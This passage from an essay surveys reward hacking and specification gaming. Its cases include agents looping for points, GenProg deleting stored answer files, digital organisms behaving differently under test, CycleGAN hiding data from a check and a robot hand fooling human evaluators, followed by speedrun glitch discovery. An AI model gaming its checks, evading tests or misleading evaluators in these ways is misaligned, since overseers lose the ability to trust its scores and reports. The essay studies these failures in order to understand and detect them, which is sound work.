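Only one of the three plain runs found the blinking platforms, after the one-hour mark. Even that network usually failed to repeat the trick. It scored near a million in eight of its 30 test games and poorly in the other 22, for an average of 263,242. Each test game began with up to 30 idle moves, which evidently changed the timing enough to spoil the sequence. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say how many runs learned to bait the enemy.

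Lehman and colleagues report that the bug raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. If 24,000 was the record for all methods, no gradient-based agent with a published score had profited from the blinking platforms. Whether one had found the baiting trick is less clear, because Lehman and colleagues call that bug known without saying who knew of it. The slope-following strategy's average score never exceeded 12,775, but three runs are too few to show that following a slope prevents the discovery, especially since two of the three plain runs also missed it.

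The training set-up also made a difference. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each training game continue after a lost life so that the agent could learn strategies that span several lives. Many reinforcement learning set-ups end the episode at the first death, and an agent trained that way could never learn that dying can raise its score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also left the rewards at their original size, whereas other researchers often clip every reward to plus or minus one, so that a high-scoring kill counts the same as a trivial gain.

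The baiting trick was close to ordinary play. An agent that hops around with an enemy behind it will sometimes fall off the edge by accident, and if the enemy is close enough, the agent scores immediately. After one such accident, the agent earns points each time it repeats the move. For the blinking platforms, ordinary play earned points throughout the first level. Only the last step, finishing the level in the particular way that triggers the bug, seems to have offered no partial credit, so the search needed luck to find it.

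In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the same method learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right, but not to come up for air, so the submarine soon ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a local optimum that is easy to reach and probably hard to leave. Surfacing interrupts the shooting and helps only later, so a small step toward learning to surface may well lower the score.

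### Rewards that grow back

Reinforcement learning agents have found similar loopholes where the supply of points replenishes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced.

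The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could earn by completing the course normally.

OpenAI does not report how long the training took or how the behaviour developed, but the scoring suggests that the loop was easy to reach through small improvements. Racing and circling both begin with hitting a target. A boat that strays into the lagoon and stays there can hit the targets again when they reappear, and a tighter or better-timed circle then scores more points per minute. Each of these changes raises the score immediately. An exhaustive search would also choose the loop over finishing the race, because the loop scores higher.

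Reward designers have a formal test for this kind of fault. Krakovna and colleagues note that intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a value Φ to every situation and pays the agent the difference when it moves from situation s to situation s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the rewards based on Φ add up to zero around any closed loop, because any gain in Φ is lost by the time the agent returns to where it started. If Φ were the boat's progress along the course, circling in the lagoon would earn no reward. But the game gives a reward each time the boat hits a target and subtracts nothing when the target reappears.

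A benchmark based on the game *StarCraft II*, in which teams of agents fight battles, had almost the same fault. Its designers rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's health or shield. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recharge. Dharna and colleagues recount that instead of killing Protoss enemies, the agents repeatedly let the shields recharge and shot them down again. A potential-based version of the reward would have deducted points whenever a shield recharged.

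Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that Whidden trained to play *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left its starting room but stopped in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. After Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map. In a 2021 contest for the dungeon game *NetHack*, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, although the purpose of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon. Agents often train on the score because fetching the amulet is so rare that it gives them almost nothing to learn from.

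### Dying on purpose

An exploit in the Atari game *Road Runner* depends on the search being weak. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the trick, which reinforcement learning agents were already known to discover. By dying at a precise moment on level 1, the agent replays part of that level, where it scores more than it would on level 2.

The *Road Runner* agent earns more on level 1 only because it has not learned to play level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call the trick a local optimum that would never trap a human player. An agent that moved on to level 2 would lose points at first and beat its old score only after much practice, so a method that keeps small improvements does not switch. An argmax searcher would presumably skip the exploit and play both levels well. In *CoastRunners*, by contrast, the loophole scored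 higher than honest play.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. A person watched a new agent for four and a half hours and blocked every move that would have lost a life on level 1. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked move. A second network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking. At first the agent rarely died, but after 16 million frames the deaths increased again. The agent had learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the rest of the game, so the blocking network presumably failed to recognize the danger.

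The agent had no information about the blocking network. It varied its actions at random and repeated the variations that got past the network, because they brought more points. The later exploit therefore extends the earlier one: a successful death already earned a reward, and the agent had to vary only where it died. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labelled frames and retrained the blocking network, which cut the deaths from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. An agent with no supervision died about once every 200 frames.

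### The underside of a block and the edge of an infinite board

The robot arm that flipped a block was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, counted only while the arm was not touching the block. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping raises that face about as high as stacking does, so the exploit earned no more reward than the intended solution. Flipping was easier, though, because a block tipped onto its side already has its former underside partly off the table, so even a half-finished flip could earn some reward. Stacking requires the arm to grip, lift, align and release the block, and the arm earns no reward while holding it.

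Krakovna and colleagues point out that the rule did not require the top face to be above the bottom face, or the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Anyone picturing a stack would assume both. Marc Schoenauer encountered a similar gap when an evolutionary algorithm searched for underground rock formations that would explain the echoes from controlled explosions. The algorithm scored very well on a standard criterion in geology, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept the results.

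In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tournament of five-in-a-row, a version of tic-tac-toe, on an infinitely large board. One entrant used a neural network that evolved to win many games by immediately placing a piece extremely far away. The rules allowed this move, but the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

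The network could name such distant squares because the units that produced the coordinates used an exponential function. If a unit turns an input x into eˣ, then an input of 5 means a square about 150 places away, and an input of 10 means one about 22,000 places away. A program that stored every square of a board 22,000 squares wide and equally high would need about 485 million entries, far more than an ordinary computer of 1997 could hold. Moves between sensible play and the crash are harmful to the player, since a piece placed 150 squares away wastes a turn without crashing the opponent. But the student's exponential encoding made that range of inputs so short that a mutation or two could cross it.

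### Eurisko and the Traveller fleets

Rules written for people have the same kinds of gaps. The science-fiction war game *Traveller* has hundreds of pages of rules. Its tournament players designed fleets on an imaginary budget of one trillion credits, then used them to fight one another. Each ship's design involved about fifty factors, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships.

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, won the national championship with a fleet designed largely by a program called Eurisko. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat had never played the game before the tournament. Most entrants brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

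In the first battle, the opponent destroyed 50 of Eurisko's ships in four rounds and lost 19 of its own 20. Eurisko lost more than two and a half ships for each one it destroyed, but it had started with nearly five times as many as its opponent. Most opponents surrendered within minutes. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it, and another ship built only to destroy any similar ship in an enemy's fleet.

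Lenat had given Eurisko descriptions of 146 concepts, such as acceleration, armour and particular weapons, each with a numerical worth. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them, analysed the results and made adjustments. For example, it lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after finding how cheaply armour could stop them. The changes were random at first. Then the program found that fleets with more ships, smaller ships or thicker armour tended to win, and it turned those patterns into rules of thumb for the next designs.

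This looks like a long chain of small steps, nearly all of which improved the fleet. A fleet can grow from 20 ships to 96 a few at a time, and each new design had to beat its predecessor. Eurisko found the unhittable ship differently, in a simulated battle where a lifeboat survived round after round while the rest of its fleet was destroyed. No series of improvements had led to the lifeboat. It was already part of a losing fleet, and its value became clear only after the other ships were gone.

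The process took about 10,000 simulated battles over several weeks, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of games behind the *Q\*bert* result. But Eurisko was not a weak optimizer, because it had an explicit description of the game and generalized from what it learned. Lenat also read the results each morning, encouraged the most promising ideas and removed mistakes. Lenat claimed 60% of the credit for the win, gave Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. No one tested that by running the program unattended, but Lenat, as its inventor, had little reason to understate its contribution.

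Lenat's search by small changes did well partly because he had designed a language to suit it. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that an earlier program had discovered mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of code, but that the same modifications almost always ruined a rule of thumb. He therefore designed a new language that broke each rule into dozens of separate entries, so that changing one entry usually produced another meaningful rule.

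The organizers changed the rules significantly for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning fleet from scratch the year before. But its rules of thumb were general enough to apply to the new game, and it won again. The organizers then said they would end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won in 1983, and Lenat withdrew. The fleets broke no rules and achieved the game's goal of winning battles, so the organizers' reaction is the main reason to call them an exploit.

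Eurisko also found a loophole in Lenat's own scoring. The program recorded which rule of thumb had created each concept, and in one run the worth of a new rule kept rising even though it had discovered nothing. The rule searched for the concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator. This exploit did not take many steps to reach, because a rule could raise its worth immediately by listing itself as the creator of even one good concept.

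### If the rules evolved too

In the tournament, people rewrote the rules between years. In principle, a computer could rewrite rules continuously, for example in a simulation with two evolving populations, one of tax schemes and one of audit rules. A scheme would score well if it left little tax to pay and attracted little suspicion, and an audit rule would score well if it flagged the schemes currently in use.

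Adapting an existing tax scheme to new audit rules would probably take small steps that help immediately, such as replacing one suspicious transaction with another that has the same effect on the tax bill. Inventing a scheme could be much harder, because its transactions might save no tax until all of them were in place.

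## Errors in measurement and in the checking of results

Even if a rule has no loopholes, whatever applies it, such as a test script or a person watching a screen, can record the wrong score. Some very simple searches have defeated checks without containing any description of them, although people often assume that only an agent that understands a check can defeat it.

### What GenProg did to its tests

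GenProg produced the empty list in an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. No test compared the output with the input, so GenProg was not penalized for losing all the numbers. Weimer reports that additional tests led to a better repair.

In another project, the researchers limited the processor time each candidate could use, because random edits can create endless loops. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program waits without computing, so it uses almost no processor time however long it runs. It is unclear whether these programs also passed tests or only avoided the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. In *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) stopped any test that took longer than eight seconds.

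Lehman and colleagues trace one GenProg case to work in which Schulte and colleagues evolved assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from a program. Fitness depended on how closely a candidate's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the stored files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the scoring program gave every candidate a perfect score.

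A single random deletion disabled the measurement for the whole population. The candidate that made it gained no advantage, because its rivals also received perfect scores, so selection played no part in spreading the deletion.

Weimer also describes a fault that arose because two test scripts, one from the programming language PHP and the other from GenProg, interpreted the number that Unix returns when a program ends differently. That number is the program's own exit code multiplied by 256, plus the number of any signal that killed it. GenProg's "repair" was a program that always crashed by accessing memory it wasn't allowed to use. Such a crash typically gives exit code 0 and signal 11, so a script that reads only the exit code gets 0, which means success.

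Checks of this kind also inflated GenProg's published results. Some test scripts in its benchmark checked only for exit code 0 and ignored what the program printed. Qi and colleagues found that for 37 of the 55 defects GenProg had reportedly repaired, none of its patches gave the correct output even on the test inputs. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the benchmark's 105 defects. When they repeated the runs that had led to incorrect patches, using corrected scripts and extra tests, GenProg found no patches.

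### How random edits reach a check

GenProg (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) starts its search by running the tests and recording which statements of the program each test executes. Statements that only the failing test executes get a weight of 1, those that a passing test also executes get a much lower weight, such as 0.01, and the rest get zero. GenProg picks statements to change according to these weights. It deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps the two, with equal probability. It never writes new code. Candidates that pass more tests are more likely to survive, and survivors exchange parts of their code.

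The weights protect features that the passing tests cover, but they also direct the search to code that no passing test executes. Deleting such code doesn't lower the score, and a third of all changes are deletions. In an early trial, a small web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. Five tests covered other functions, such as fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. When Weimer's team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

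The search receives a score for each candidate, but it has no representation of a test and no information about how the scoring program computed the score. The candidate and the scoring program run on the same computer and share its disk and operating system, so a candidate that changes either may change its score by accident.

This can happen in a very small search. Schulte and colleagues used populations of 40 programs for at most ten generations, or about 400 candidates. Most of their repairs needed only a few changes, and some needed a single swap. Their edits had no safety checks, so a mutated program could run arbitrary code. The team therefore tested candidates inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shields the real one. Any answer files inside the virtual machine are still exposed to the programs being tested.

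Incorrect programs that pass the tests are also common. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied the patches available to two later repair systems. They typically found at most one correct patch per defect, but orders of magnitude more incorrect patches that passed every test. If a search space holds one correct patch and a hundred incorrect ones that pass, trying them in random order finds the correct one first about 1 per cent of the time.

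Weimer advises asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass each test. For example, a program that prints nothing will pass a test that only checks that the output lacks a forbidden word.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete with one another. An organism that performs certain computing tasks gets to run its code faster, and so copies itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and tried to keep improvements in copying speed out of the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

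Copying rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so even the fastest copiers passed the test.

Lehman and colleagues do not record the order of the mutations, but two steps would have been enough. First, a mutation could have made an organism stop copying itself on the test inputs. This would have done it little harm in the ordinary environment if those inputs seldom appeared there, and the test would not have removed the organism because it copied no faster than its parent. The second step could then have been any mutation that sped up copying in the ordinary environment, since the test could no longer detect it. The first step brought no benefit by itself, so the lineage would have had to acquire it by chance, which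 would explain the delay before the rates rose.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the ordinary environment. The inputs no longer distinguished the test from the ordinary environment, but the organisms' copying rates still rose. They had evolved to perform, only some of the time and at random, the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test by not performing it, and could then perform it later to copy itself faster.

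If each mutant has a 50 per cent chance of passing a test, the test does little to stop mutants in a large population. Among ten such mutants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent, and those that pass then multiply.

The successful repair removed the separate test. Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any running organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain from copying slowly in one environment and quickly in another, because the system now measured its speed in the environment where speed mattered.

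### Circuits that used their surroundings

Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a real chip whose internal connections a computer can rearrange. The circuits had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the search found a circuit that did this perfectly.

The circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Thompson then disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no change, but the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between the parts, which a human designer would not have considered.

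The score was accurate, since the circuit did distinguish the two signals. But it did not reliably predict how the circuit would perform on another chip or in a colder room, because the search had tested neither. Lehman and colleagues therefore class the circuit as an unexpected but valid solution. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on whether the designer wanted one working chip or a design to manufacture. The search kept any arrangement that improved the score, even if the improvement came from a stray field between two unconnected parts.

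In Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's experiment of 2002, the measurement itself was at fault. Dharna and colleagues describe how they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, on a board where a computer could switch connections between transistors. They left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm, to see whether evolution would find another way to keep time. The score rewarded three things:

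1. Producing any measurable signal, even noise
2. Matching a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second
3. Keeping that frequency steady

One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating a wave itself.

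The scoring system sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency of 25 kHz. A passing radio signal could look steady for that long. A longer sample, or several samples taken minutes apart, would probably have shown that the signal fluctuated. The first reward also favored circuits that faintly amplified background noise over silent ones, so selection could gradually improve the amplifier before the circuit produced anything like the target wave.

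A similar mistake about who did the work occurred in early experiments on the *StarCraft II* benchmark. The learning agents' rewards rose steadily, but the agents had only learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought well, and the agents received the reward.

### Judges that saw too little

When people judge the results, their view of what the agent did can be a source of error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for training agents on tasks that are hard to score with a formula. The agent starts with random movements. From time to time, a person watches two short clips and chooses the better one. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score highly on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*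 (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people needed to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour.

In one task, an agent was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. It learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to evaluators who saw the scene from a single angle. From one angle, everything along a line of sight appears in the same place, and size is a weak cue to depth. A hand 10 per cent nearer to the camera than the object looks only about 11 per cent larger than it would beside the object.

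Neither account includes how long the agent took to learn this, but it could have learned it through small improvements. A hand that moves towards the right part of the picture looks closer to success than one that moves elsewhere, so a person would tend to prefer a clip of the first. A real grasp also requires the right depth and control of the fingers. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

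The agent received a number from the fitted reward function, which was higher for positions that had looked good to people. The agent did not need to know that anyone was watching to learn what OpenAI describes as a policy that "trick[s] the evaluators".

A test can also fail to measure what it should if its material contains an unintended pattern. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to study how a network can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each network encountered a series of edible and poisonous objects and received a reward or punishment for what it ate. They changed which objects were edible in every generation so that each network had to learn during its own lifetime.

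Some networks scored highly although they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected. Food and poison always alternated, so these networks refused the next object after food and ate the next object after poison. This rule requires remembering only one event, which is much simpler than learning to recognize each object, so it was probably easy for evolution to find. Presenting the objects in random order removed the pattern.

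CycleGAN, an image-translation program described by Dharna and colleagues, passed a training check by hiding information. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again, and the training procedure compared the final image with the original to check that the map preserved the photograph's content. A map has too little detail to reconstruct a photograph, but the network added a faint pattern to the map, almost invisible to people, that encoded the missing detail. In one case, it restored black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. Such networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to reduce error, and every trace of the photograph that survives in the map makes the final image slightly more accurate. The concealment did not require any intent to conceal, because a second network penalized maps that looked wrong, and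 visible traces would have raised that penalty.

Some false readings take several steps to trigger. In a *NetHack* task, an agent had to descend through the dungeon to find a character called the Oracle. An agent trained by Klissarov and colleagues in 2024 appeared to succeed 40 per cent of the time, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so the game displayed nearby monsters as random other creatures. Whenever a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success.

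Earlier methods had not found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues gave their agent additional rewards based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game, and suspected that these rewards led it to explore rarer parts of the game. Eating the mould brings no task reward until a monster beside the agent takes on the right appearance, so an agent that seldom eats moulds is unlikely to discover that eating them can lead to the reward.

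### Accidental and deliberate interference

A search interferes with a check accidentally when it stumbles on the interference and repeats it, if at all, only because of the score. Interference is deliberate when a system has some internal model of the check and acts because that model predicts a better recorded result. Krakovna and colleagues imagine reward tampering by a "very advanced AI system", but GenProg's candidate damaged the stored standard of success by accident, in a project that tried only a few hundred programs per run. The damage alone is therefore little evidence of how capable the system is.

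Interference that brings no benefit is some evidence that the interference is accidental. Weimer lists GenProg candidates that killed the program that had launched them, and others that used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself. Some sent so many emails to the developers that Amazon, whose computers they ran on, warned the team about spam. None of this would have raised a score. Random edits would occasionally cause such damage, whereas a system with a model of the check should interfere mainly where doing so raises its score. Researchers could measure the rate of accidental interference directly by running the same random edits without selection and counting how many damage the check.

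The timing of the first success also helps distinguish a blind search from a system that understands the check. A blind search should interfere with the check no more often than chance until an accidental success is rewarded, and then more often if the reward goes to the candidate responsible. A system that understands the check could interfere on its first attempt, without any earlier reward. This comparison requires a log of every trial, including the failures, which the published accounts of the GenProg and grasping cases don't include.

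An experimenter can also change the check, for example by renaming the answer files or filming from a new angle. An accidental exploit should then fail until the search happens to find a new one, while a system that models the check may adapt at once. Ofria made such a change by switching to random inputs, which defeated the original trick, and the organisms had to evolve a different one.

Behaving differently during a test does not by itself show that an optimizer recognizes the test. Ofria's first organisms stopped copying themselves during tests because they were responding to certain input values. The same values would presumably have stopped them from copying in the ordinary environment too. Language models that alter their evaluation code are harder to classify, because their training text describes how tests work.

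Dharna and colleagues report a case from PAIRED, a system in which one program made a simulated robotics task harder or easier for two learning agents by changing the resistance of a joint as they moved. The program's reward was the difference between the agents' scores. It began to apply stronger forces to one agent than to the other, as though it could tell them apart, and the researchers never fully established how. The agents may have developed different habits, with the program responding to the positions each tended to reach. Placing both agents in identical positions would test this. If the program still applied different forces, it would have to be using some other information to identify them.

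## People who search for loopholes: speedrunners, taxpayers and firms

People who exploit rules usually understand the check they are getting around. Taxpayers can read the tax schedule, and speedrunners, who try to finish a video game as fast as possible, can trace some of their tricks to a few bytes of the game's memory. Human exploits are therefore poor evidence about weak optimizers. They are better evidence about local search, because even a person who reasons well may look for exploits by making small changes to something that already works.

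### How speedrunners find glitches

A speedrunner's objective is the clock, and a glitch that skips part of a game can take minutes or even hours off it. SiliconANGLE (2015) compares the persistence with which speedrunners hunt for glitches to that of a model employee in software testing. They have several ways of doing it:

| Method | What people do | Local or global |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Notice something odd during ordinary play | Random, but only around the way people normally play |
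| Repeated small variation | Retry a trick with a slightly different angle, position or timing | Local |
| Shared notes | Start from other players' discoveries and combine them | Local steps from many starting points |
| Saved states | Reload the moment before a trick and try again | Local, with much cheaper trials |
| Tool-assisted play | Choose the buttons for every single frame | Local, with much finer steps |
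| Reading the program code | Look for missing checks and work out how to reach them | Closest to global, since it needs no starting point in play |
| Brute-force scripts | Let a program try every input within a small range | Exhaustive inside the range, blind outside it |

Several of these methods depend on an emulator, a program that imitates a games console on an ordinary computer. An emulator can save the complete state of a game and restore it later. If a trick comes 20 minutes into a game and takes five seconds, a player with a saved state can attempt it 240 times in the 20 minutes it would take to replay the game to that point. An emulator can also advance a game frame by frame. Players use this to make tool-assisted speedruns, which are files of button presses that anyone can replay and study.

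Many searches start with an accident. Kill Screen's *A new Mario 64 glitch has been discovered, and it's worth $1000* describes glitches as inherently unpredictable and says speedrunners try to control them afterwards. Particle.news' *Speedrunners Demonstrate First Arbitrary Code Execution in Super Mario Bros* reports that a clip of a crash in a related game prompted the investigation that let players reprogram *Super Mario Bros.* from inside the game.

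A person reading the code finds a value that the program fails to check, then works backwards to the button presses that would make the program go wrong. Unlike the other methods, this doesn't require comparing candidates, and it can lead to behaviour that no player would have tried as a variation on normal play.

### A missing speed limit in Super Mario 64

The best-known glitch in *Super Mario 64*, a 1996 game for the Nintendo 64, is the backwards long jump, which requires no knowledge of the game's memory. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* explains that the game multiplies Mario's horizontal speed by 3/2 whenever he starts a long jump. The game then reduces any speed above 48 to 48, but backward speeds are negative, so this check never limits them. For example, it leaves a speed of −900 unchanged because −900 is less than 48.

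Drag normally removes the extra speed before Mario can jump again. If something interrupts the jump early enough, he keeps most of the gain and the next jump multiplies it. Ignoring drag, his backward speed after n jumps is:

|vₙ| = |v₀| · 1.5ⁿ

Mario starts at a speed of 16 and reaches 54 after three jumps, already above the forward limit. He reaches about 920 after ten jumps and about three million after thirty. TASVideos, a site that collects tool-assisted speedruns, defines speed in this game as the number of units Mario moves in one frame, and the game runs at 30 frames a second. At 920 units per frame, he can be in front of a wall at one collision check and behind it at the next, just as the simulated feet in earlier cases sank into the floor between checks. According to Wikipedia's *Backwards long jump*, speedrunners use this to pass through walls and doors and finish the game with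 16 stars or none.

A local search could plausibly find this trick. After one interrupted backward jump, every further jump adds speed that the player can see on the screen. The first interrupted jump takes luck, but players spend a lot of time jumping around on stairs and slopes. They also used the trick before they understood it. SDA Knowledge Base's *Super Mario 64*, written by speedrunners, says that the jump puzzled glitch finders and attributes it to a minor oversight by the programmers.

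The date of the discovery is uncertain. *Backwards long jump glitch*, a draft encyclopedia article by SnowyCinema, traces the first known mention to a November 2000 issue of Club Nintendo magazine, which described how to climb a supposedly endless staircase with 50 stars instead of the required 70. But VGFacts' *Super Mario 64* records that Nintendo had already limited backward speed in a Japanese edition of July 1997. Either the programmers noticed the flaw themselves or players knew about it years before the magazine described it.

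The same omission makes several other tricks possible. Ukikipedia's *Speed* lists two more ways to build up backward speed: walking and riding a shell. When Nintendo re-released the game in September 2020 without the backwards long jump, players were soon sharing a substitute, in which Mario builds up speed by kicking off the walls in one part of the castle. GoNintendo thought it might take much more patience and skill than the original. Removing one exploit had led players to a related one, as happened with the evolved organisms when Ofria changed the test.

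### Reprogramming Super Mario World

In *Super Mario World*, players can make the game run their own instructions, a technique called arbitrary code execution. A console stores everything as numbers, including the positions of enemies and the program's instructions. If a fault sends the processor to the wrong part of memory, it treats the numbers there as instructions.

A player known as anta found an early exploit related to this one. According to the TASVideos description of a later run, when Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides, spits out an object, the game writes the object's position into its row of a table. In the glitch, the row number is 255, far beyond the end of the table, so the game overwrites other memory. Anta published only the file of button presses and some notes in Japanese, so other members of the tool-assisted speedrunning community had to replay the file to work out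 what the game was doing.

In January 2014, *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) presented a "total control" run that took over the game completely, and an audience at a speedrunning event saw it work on a real console. The run lasts 2 minutes and 25 seconds, or 8,726 frames. Nobody could find such a run by trying input files at random, because the number of possible files of that length has more than 31,000 digits, even if each of the Super Nintendo controller's twelve buttons is only either pressed or not.

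People later performed a version of the exploit by hand. Hackaday (2015) credits a player called Jeffw356 with finding the "credits warp", which jumps from an early level to the closing credits, on an emulator. A speedrunner called SethBling then showed that it worked on the original hardware. Bram.us' *Super Mario World “Credits Warp”* (2015) and freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) describe the main steps:

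1. The player arranges turtle shells so that the game's table of horizontal positions holds chosen numbers.
2. The player makes a switch appear at the right point in the sequence, puts it down on one exact pixel, and gets rid of two pieces of broken block at nearly exact heights.
3. Yoshi eats a Chuck, an enemy that he normally can't eat. This makes the processor run improper code, which usually crashes the game.
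4. Because of the preparation, the processor reads the positions of the objects as instructions.
5. Those instructions change the number that stores the game's mode from 0x14, normal play, to 0x1C, partway through the credits.

No step is useful alone. Arranging the shells wastes time, and eating the Chuck without first arranging them almost always ends the run. A hill climber that scored attempts by how quickly they finished the game would reject both changes.

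Knowing what is in the game's memory solves this problem by giving the player intermediate goals. Suppose three positions must each have one exact value out of 256. Random placement gets all three right about once in 16.8 million attempts, and the player can't tell from the game when two of the three are correct. A player who can see the memory can set each position separately, in at most 768 attempts. Kotaku Australia describes a video in which SethBling displays the game's memory as a field of grey pixels beside the game, so that viewers can watch the numbers change.

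The intermediate goals still allow many small improvements, and refining a route that already works is ordinary local search. SethBling finished the game in about six minutes, and freek.dev soon added that another player, Carlsagan42, had done it in under two.

People who read the code have since found other routes. A separate run description on TASVideos explains an exploit in which the game unpacks corrupted graphics into a space of 3,072 bytes without checking whether they fit. The data spill over until they reach a routine that starts 54,016 bytes from the beginning of that space. The game runs this routine in every frame with moving objects on screen, so a player who controls the data can replace part of the program. Garbled graphics alone would give a player little reason to suspect this, but anyone who knew the memory layout could calculate the distance to the routine.

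### Crashing Tetris

The Nintendo Entertainment System version of *Tetris* has no ending. At level 29 the pieces start to fall twice as fast, and the programmers assumed nobody would survive beyond that, according to the MetaFilter post *You weren't supposed to get this far* (2023). Players got past level 29 by inventing faster ways to press the buttons, most recently "rolling" in 2020.

In 2021 the developer Greg Cannon wrote StackRabbit, a program that plays *Tetris*, to explore levels that no person could reach. Tom's Hardware reports that it got to level 237 before the game crashed. StackRabbit was built to keep playing, so the crash simply ended its game, but people then made crashing the game a goal. They worked out that the fault lay in the scoring code and that whether the game crashed depended on how the player cleared lines. They thought a crash was possible in theory from level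 155 onward.

On 21 December 2023, Willis Gibson, a 13-year-old who plays as Blue Scuti, became the first human player to crash NES Tetris. He had cleared 1,511 lines in about 40 minutes. Guinness World Records' *First player to reach the killscreen in Tetris (NES)* lists the crash at level 157 with a score of 6,850,560, although its summary gives the date as 26 December. Biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* reports that two more players, Fractal161 and PixelAndy, crashed the game about two weeks later, both at level 155.

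The crash only partly fits the definition of an exploit, because the people responsible for the game welcomed it. Fortune (2024) quotes Maya Rogers, the chief executive of Tetris, congratulating Gibson on an "extraordinary accomplishment". The crash is still useful evidence about search, because finding the fault and reaching it were clearly separate tasks. Players already knew roughly where the crash would be and what would trigger it, and Gibson played well enough to get there.

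The estimate of level 155 was slightly wrong. In *Submission #10117*, janus (2025) tried to crash the game as quickly as possible with emulator tools and found that finishing level 154 with a single line could do it. Janus also "tried every possibility for level 153" without a crash. This exhaustive search of a very small region gave a reason to think there was nothing to find there, which trying small variations cannot give. It doesn't rule out a crash by a method janus didn't include. A TASVideos judge rejected the run in January 2026 because someone else had already made a faster one, which the site had also rejected, as badly optimized.

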